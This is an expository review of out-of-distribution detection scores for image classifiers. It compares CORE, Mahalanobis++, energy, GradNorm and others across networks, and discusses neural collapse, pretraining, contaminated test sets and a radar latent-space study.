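Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, split a feature vector into a component along the predicted class's weights and a residual at right angles to it. They look for extra evidence in the residual, which does not affect that class's logit. They compute the cosine between the residual and the class's average residual, put this cosine and the energy on a common scale, and add the two to get the score.

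For example, suppose the weights for 3 and 5 are (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), and the 3s average (4, 1, 0), so their typical residual is (0, 1, 0). An ordinary 3 at (4.1, 1.2, 0.1) has a residual cosine of nearly 1, while an unfamiliar image at (4.1, 0.1, 1.2) has a residual cosine of 0.08. The two images get identical logits, so only their residuals distinguish them.

This score depends on neural collapse being incomplete. If collapse were complete and the overall mean lay at the origin, each class mean would point in the same direction as that class's weights, and the average residual would be zero. Familiar images had higher residual cosines than unfamiliar ones in all five networks tested, by an average of 0.05 to 0.09 in the three convolutional networks and about 0.3 in the two transformers.

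The table gives average AUROCs for two of the networks, calculated from the published results for each dataset. ComboOOD is an earlier method that adds a Mahalanobis score to a nearest-neighbour score.

| Score | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, near | Far | Swin-B on ImageNet, near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 79.8% | 80.5% | 82.1% | 85.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 79.2% | 82.3% | 77.9% | 87.1% |
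| Mahalanobis on normalised features | 73.2% | 83.8% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| ComboOOD | 78.3% | 90.9% | 80.6% | 82.4% |
| CORE | 78.4% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 91.9% |

With the ResNet-18, the three purely distance-based scores beat energy only on far-OOD images. With the Swin transformer, the normalised Mahalanobis score beats energy on both near- and far-OOD images. CORE is the most consistent of the five scores, though it doesn't beat energy on near-OOD images with the ResNet-18.

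Part of CORE's lead on ImageNet arose because the main experiments gave every detector that needed training images only about 13 per class. On a vision transformer, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 45% with about 13 images per class, 37% with ten times as many and 78% with the full training set, so the very low figures are not inherent to transformer features. With the full training set, the average AUROC over three ImageNet networks was 87.9% for CORE, 86.3% for the normalised Mahalanobis score and 85.3% for ComboOOD. CORE's lead over ComboOOD shrank from about 11 points to less than 3.

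Yang and colleagues argue that the two parts of the score fail almost independently because they come from perpendicular components. But perpendicular components can still vary together, and the energy also depends on the weights of the other classes, which can overlap with the residual. In the two cases plotted, the correlations between the two parts were 0.3 and 0.4. These are low enough for each part to add something, but the geometry doesn't guarantee low correlations.

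### A comparison of two kinds of network

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* examines how the best score depends on the network. The February 2026 version compares a convolutional VGG-13 trained from scratch with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. It uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the broad categories of CIFAR-100, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

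They also varied the training method. One method keeps an ordinary classifier and trains an extra module to predict the probability of the correct class. Another trains the network to output a confidence estimate, and lets it receive part of the correct answer during training at the expense of a penalty. A third adds an output for abstaining.

They graded the unfamiliar datasets as near, mid or far using four distances measured with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. House-number images counted as mid for the CIFAR networks but far for Tiny ImageNet. OpenOOD puts them in the far group for CIFAR, so "far" results from the two sources are not directly comparable.

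The main measure also differs from AUROC. It averages, over all thresholds, the share of images that the detector accepts although the network's answer is wrong. To turn these results into a ranking, the authors proceeded as follows:

1. Rank the scores within each test, where a test is one combination of dataset, training method and run.
2. Use a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.
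3. Compare every pair of scores, with a correction for the number of comparisons.
4. Report the best group of scores that the tests can't tell apart.

Their worked example ranked six scores over 15 tests by how well they detected a CIFAR-10 network's errors on familiar images. A generalised entropy of the probabilities had an average rank of 1.7 and the learned confidence 2.2, and these two formed the best group. Softmax confidence averaged 3.1 and energy was last at 5.5. Ranks make tests with different scales comparable, but they don't show how much better the top score is.

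| Task | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | Softmax confidence, generalised entropy | Softmax confidence, generalised entropy |
| Near shift | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |
| Mid and far shift | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |

NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the input's similarity to nearby training images. fDBD uses the distance to the decision boundaries, and CTM uses the cosine similarity between the input's features and the closest class weights. GradNorm measures how much the output weights would change if training pushed the network to give every class the same probability. Kernel PCA error measures how poorly a curved surface fitted to the training features reproduces the features of a new input.

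So distance and geometry help the convolutional network mainly when the shift is strong, which agrees with the ImageNet results. A user who mostly wants to catch ordinary mistakes on known classes would do better with the probabilities.

### Does neural collapse explain the ranking?

The paper attributes the difference between the two networks to neural collapse. In the VGG-13, each class's weights point almost along its mean, so an input's cosine with the closest weights measures how near it is to a cluster. In the transformer, the weights and means point in different directions, and scores that don't rely on one direction per class do better. The table gives NC1 and a measure of misalignment between weights and class means, which is 0 if they match and 2 if they are at right angles.

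| Training data | NC1, VGG-13 | NC1, transformer | Misalignment, VGG-13 | Misalignment, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.002 | 0.037 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

The figures support the explanation about alignment better than the one about tight clusters. On CIFAR-10, the transformer's NC1 is only one and a half times that of the VGG-13, while its misalignment is 40 times greater. The paper also attributes CTM's weaker results on CIFAR-100 to a lack of tight clusters, but NC1 is no higher there than on CIFAR-10. Misalignment is four times higher on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which fits the paper's explanation of fDBD's success on CIFAR-100.

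Detection can also improve without tighter clusters. Removing directions in which the training features vary little made NNGuide and a version of CTM better at detecting mid-shift images with the VGG-13. The removal left NC1 almost unchanged on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on CIFAR-100. The authors infer that detection improves because of how the removal changes the features of unfamiliar images, which NC1 does not measure.

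The explanation remains tentative because the two networks differ in both architecture and pretraining. The recommendation for transformers also doesn't hold for every transformer. In the CORE experiments, GradNorm had an AUROC of 52% on one ImageNet transformer and 39% on another. *A Systematic Analysis* reports that plain GradNorm did much worse than versions that first project the features onto their main directions, so the two papers partly tested different scores.

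Tuning can also change how detectors rank. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which covers 56 ImageNet networks, warns that detectors' default settings usually suit networks trained with an ordinary recipe and may bias comparisons with networks trained in other ways. It therefore tunes important settings on a separate set of familiar and unfamiliar images.

### What pretraining adds

Pretraining can teach a network to detect differences that the final task doesn't need. In the earlier example with holes and legs, a network first trained on letters would have had to detect legs to recognise an A. Later training on digits might not remove that feature, so the A could land outside both digit clusters.

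The output layer may still give the wrong answer. *A Systematic Analysis* describes a network that learned to distinguish dogs, foxes, wolves and coyotes in pretraining and then trained on a task that included only dogs from that group. Its new boundary for "dog" would probably enclose all four animals. Softmax confidence could then be high for a wolf, but a distance-based score could detect the wolf if its features remained apart from those of dogs.

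Müller and Hein's results include pairs of networks with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 categories. These are the FPR95 figures for two pairs:

| Network | Softmax, near | Mahalanobis++, near | Softmax, far | Mahalanobis++, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 51.7% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, pretrained | 50.8% | 34.7% | 26.9% | 11.9% |
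| SwinV2-B | 73.9% | 59.6% | 54.6% | 27.1% |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained | 56.0% | 46.7% | 35.1% | 13.3% |

Pretraining greatly improved both Mahalanobis++ and softmax confidence, and Mahalanobis++ stayed ahead. Its lead did not generally grow, and on far-OOD images it shrank because softmax confidence improved so much. For SwinV2 on near-OOD images, the ordinary Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of about 70% with or without pretraining. Pretraining improved that score only once the feature vectors were scaled to the same length.

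On CIFAR-100, the advantage was larger for a pretrained vision transformer than for a ResNet-18. Replacing softmax confidence with Mahalanobis++ lowered the average FPR95 over six unfamiliar datasets from 81% to 73% for the ResNet-18, and from 52% to 19% for a small transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The poor results for distance-based scores on CIFAR-100 are therefore due to the networks as well as the dataset.

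### Are the unfamiliar classes really new?

A class can be absent from the final task and still have appeared in pretraining. For example, Tiny ImageNet consists of downsized ImageNet photographs, so a transformer pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to recognise its classes, even if the dataset is used as unfamiliar data. *A Systematic Analysis* acknowledges that it did not fully check for such overlap.

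The same problem affects SSB-hard, one of the two near-OOD sets in Müller and Hein's tests, because its classes come from ImageNet-21k. If earlier exposure explained most of the benefit of pretraining, pretraining should help more on SSB-hard than on NINCO, the other near-OOD set. Pretraining lowered the FPR95 of ConvNeXtV2-B with Mahalanobis++ by 18 points on SSB-hard and 22 on NINCO. This is weak evidence against that explanation, since ImageNet-21k is broad enough to include many of NINCO's classes too.

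Exposure to a category during pretraining helps users whose unfamiliar inputs are everyday photographs. But it means the test doesn't measure how the network would handle a category that was also absent from pretraining. This matters most for specialised images, such as those from a new medical scanner, which a general collection of photographs is unlikely to cover.

Some images in out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets show classes that the detector should accept. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein examined this problem in 2023 and created NINCO, a test set from which they removed images of ImageNet classes. Müller and Hein later noted that most of the OOD datasets in OpenOOD contain images of these classes.

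A few mislabelled images can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs labelled as unfamiliar actually show known classes. Detector X correctly rejects all 900 unfamiliar ones and correctly accepts 95 of the other 100, but those 95 count as errors and give it an FPR95 of 9.5%. Detector Y wrongly accepts 45 of the 900 and wrongly rejects 60 of the 100, perhaps because the known object is small or partly hidden. It accepts 85 images in total, so its FPR95 is 8.5%, which is better than X's even though Y does worse on both groups.

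On the cleaned NINCO images, Mahalanobis++ lowered the average FPR95 of the 44 networks from 53.8% to 42.9%. This drop of 10.9 points is larger than the 7.6-point drop over all five datasets, so the benefit of dividing by length does not depend on contaminated images. NINCO was much easier than SSB-hard, where Mahalanobis++ had an average FPR95 of about 63%. Contamination may explain some of that gap, but the unfamiliar classes in SSB-hard may also be more similar to the known ones.

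### Do better classifiers detect better?

Vaze, Han and colleagues argued in *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?* (2022) that networks that classify known classes more accurately also tend to recognise new ones better. Müller and Hein's results for 44 networks broadly support this. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the FPR95 of Mahalanobis++ is about −0.76, so more accurate networks usually accept fewer unfamiliar images.

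Pretraining tends to improve both accuracy and detection, so accuracy is not the only cause of better detection. A large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k was 81.5% accurate and had an FPR95 of 27%. EfficientNetV2-L, trained without ImageNet-21k, was more accurate (85.7%) but had an FPR95 of 35%. Even the most accurate of the 44 networks (90.1%) accepted 29% of near-OOD images with Mahalanobis++, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' argument that scale alone does not remove overlap.

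Two vision transformers allow a closer comparison because they started from the same pretrained network and differed only in fine-tuning, including the learning rate and image augmentations. The second was slightly more accurate, at 85.1% against 84.5%, but its FPR95 with the ordinary Mahalanobis score was 54%, compared with 26% for the first. With Mahalanobis++, the gap narrowed to 38% against 28%. A small change in fine-tuning can therefore make a distance-based score perform worse without reducing accuracy.

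A related hope is that distance in latent space could predict where a network will make mistakes. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested this on radar images. Its authors trained ResNet-20 networks on simulated images of ten kinds of object, after adding heavy random noise to help the networks cope with real radar. They then used the distance to the nearest training features to flag outliers, with a threshold meant to reject 1% of noisy simulated images. The table gives the range over four trained networks:

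| Test images | Share flagged as outliers |
|---|---|
| Simulated, with the training noise | 1–2% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% |
| Real radar, similar viewing angle | 16–32% |
| Real radar, much higher viewing angle | 82–96% |
| Photographs of objects | 100% |
| Random noise | 100% |

The detector recognised the photographs and the pure noise perfectly, but the images it flagged as outliers did not match the networks' mistakes. It flagged more of the clean simulated images than of the similar real ones, although the networks classified the clean images more accurately. The clean images had unusual features because they lacked the noise used in training, but removing that noise did not make the objects harder to recognise. On the real images taken from the higher angle, the network with the most outliers was also the most accurate of the four.
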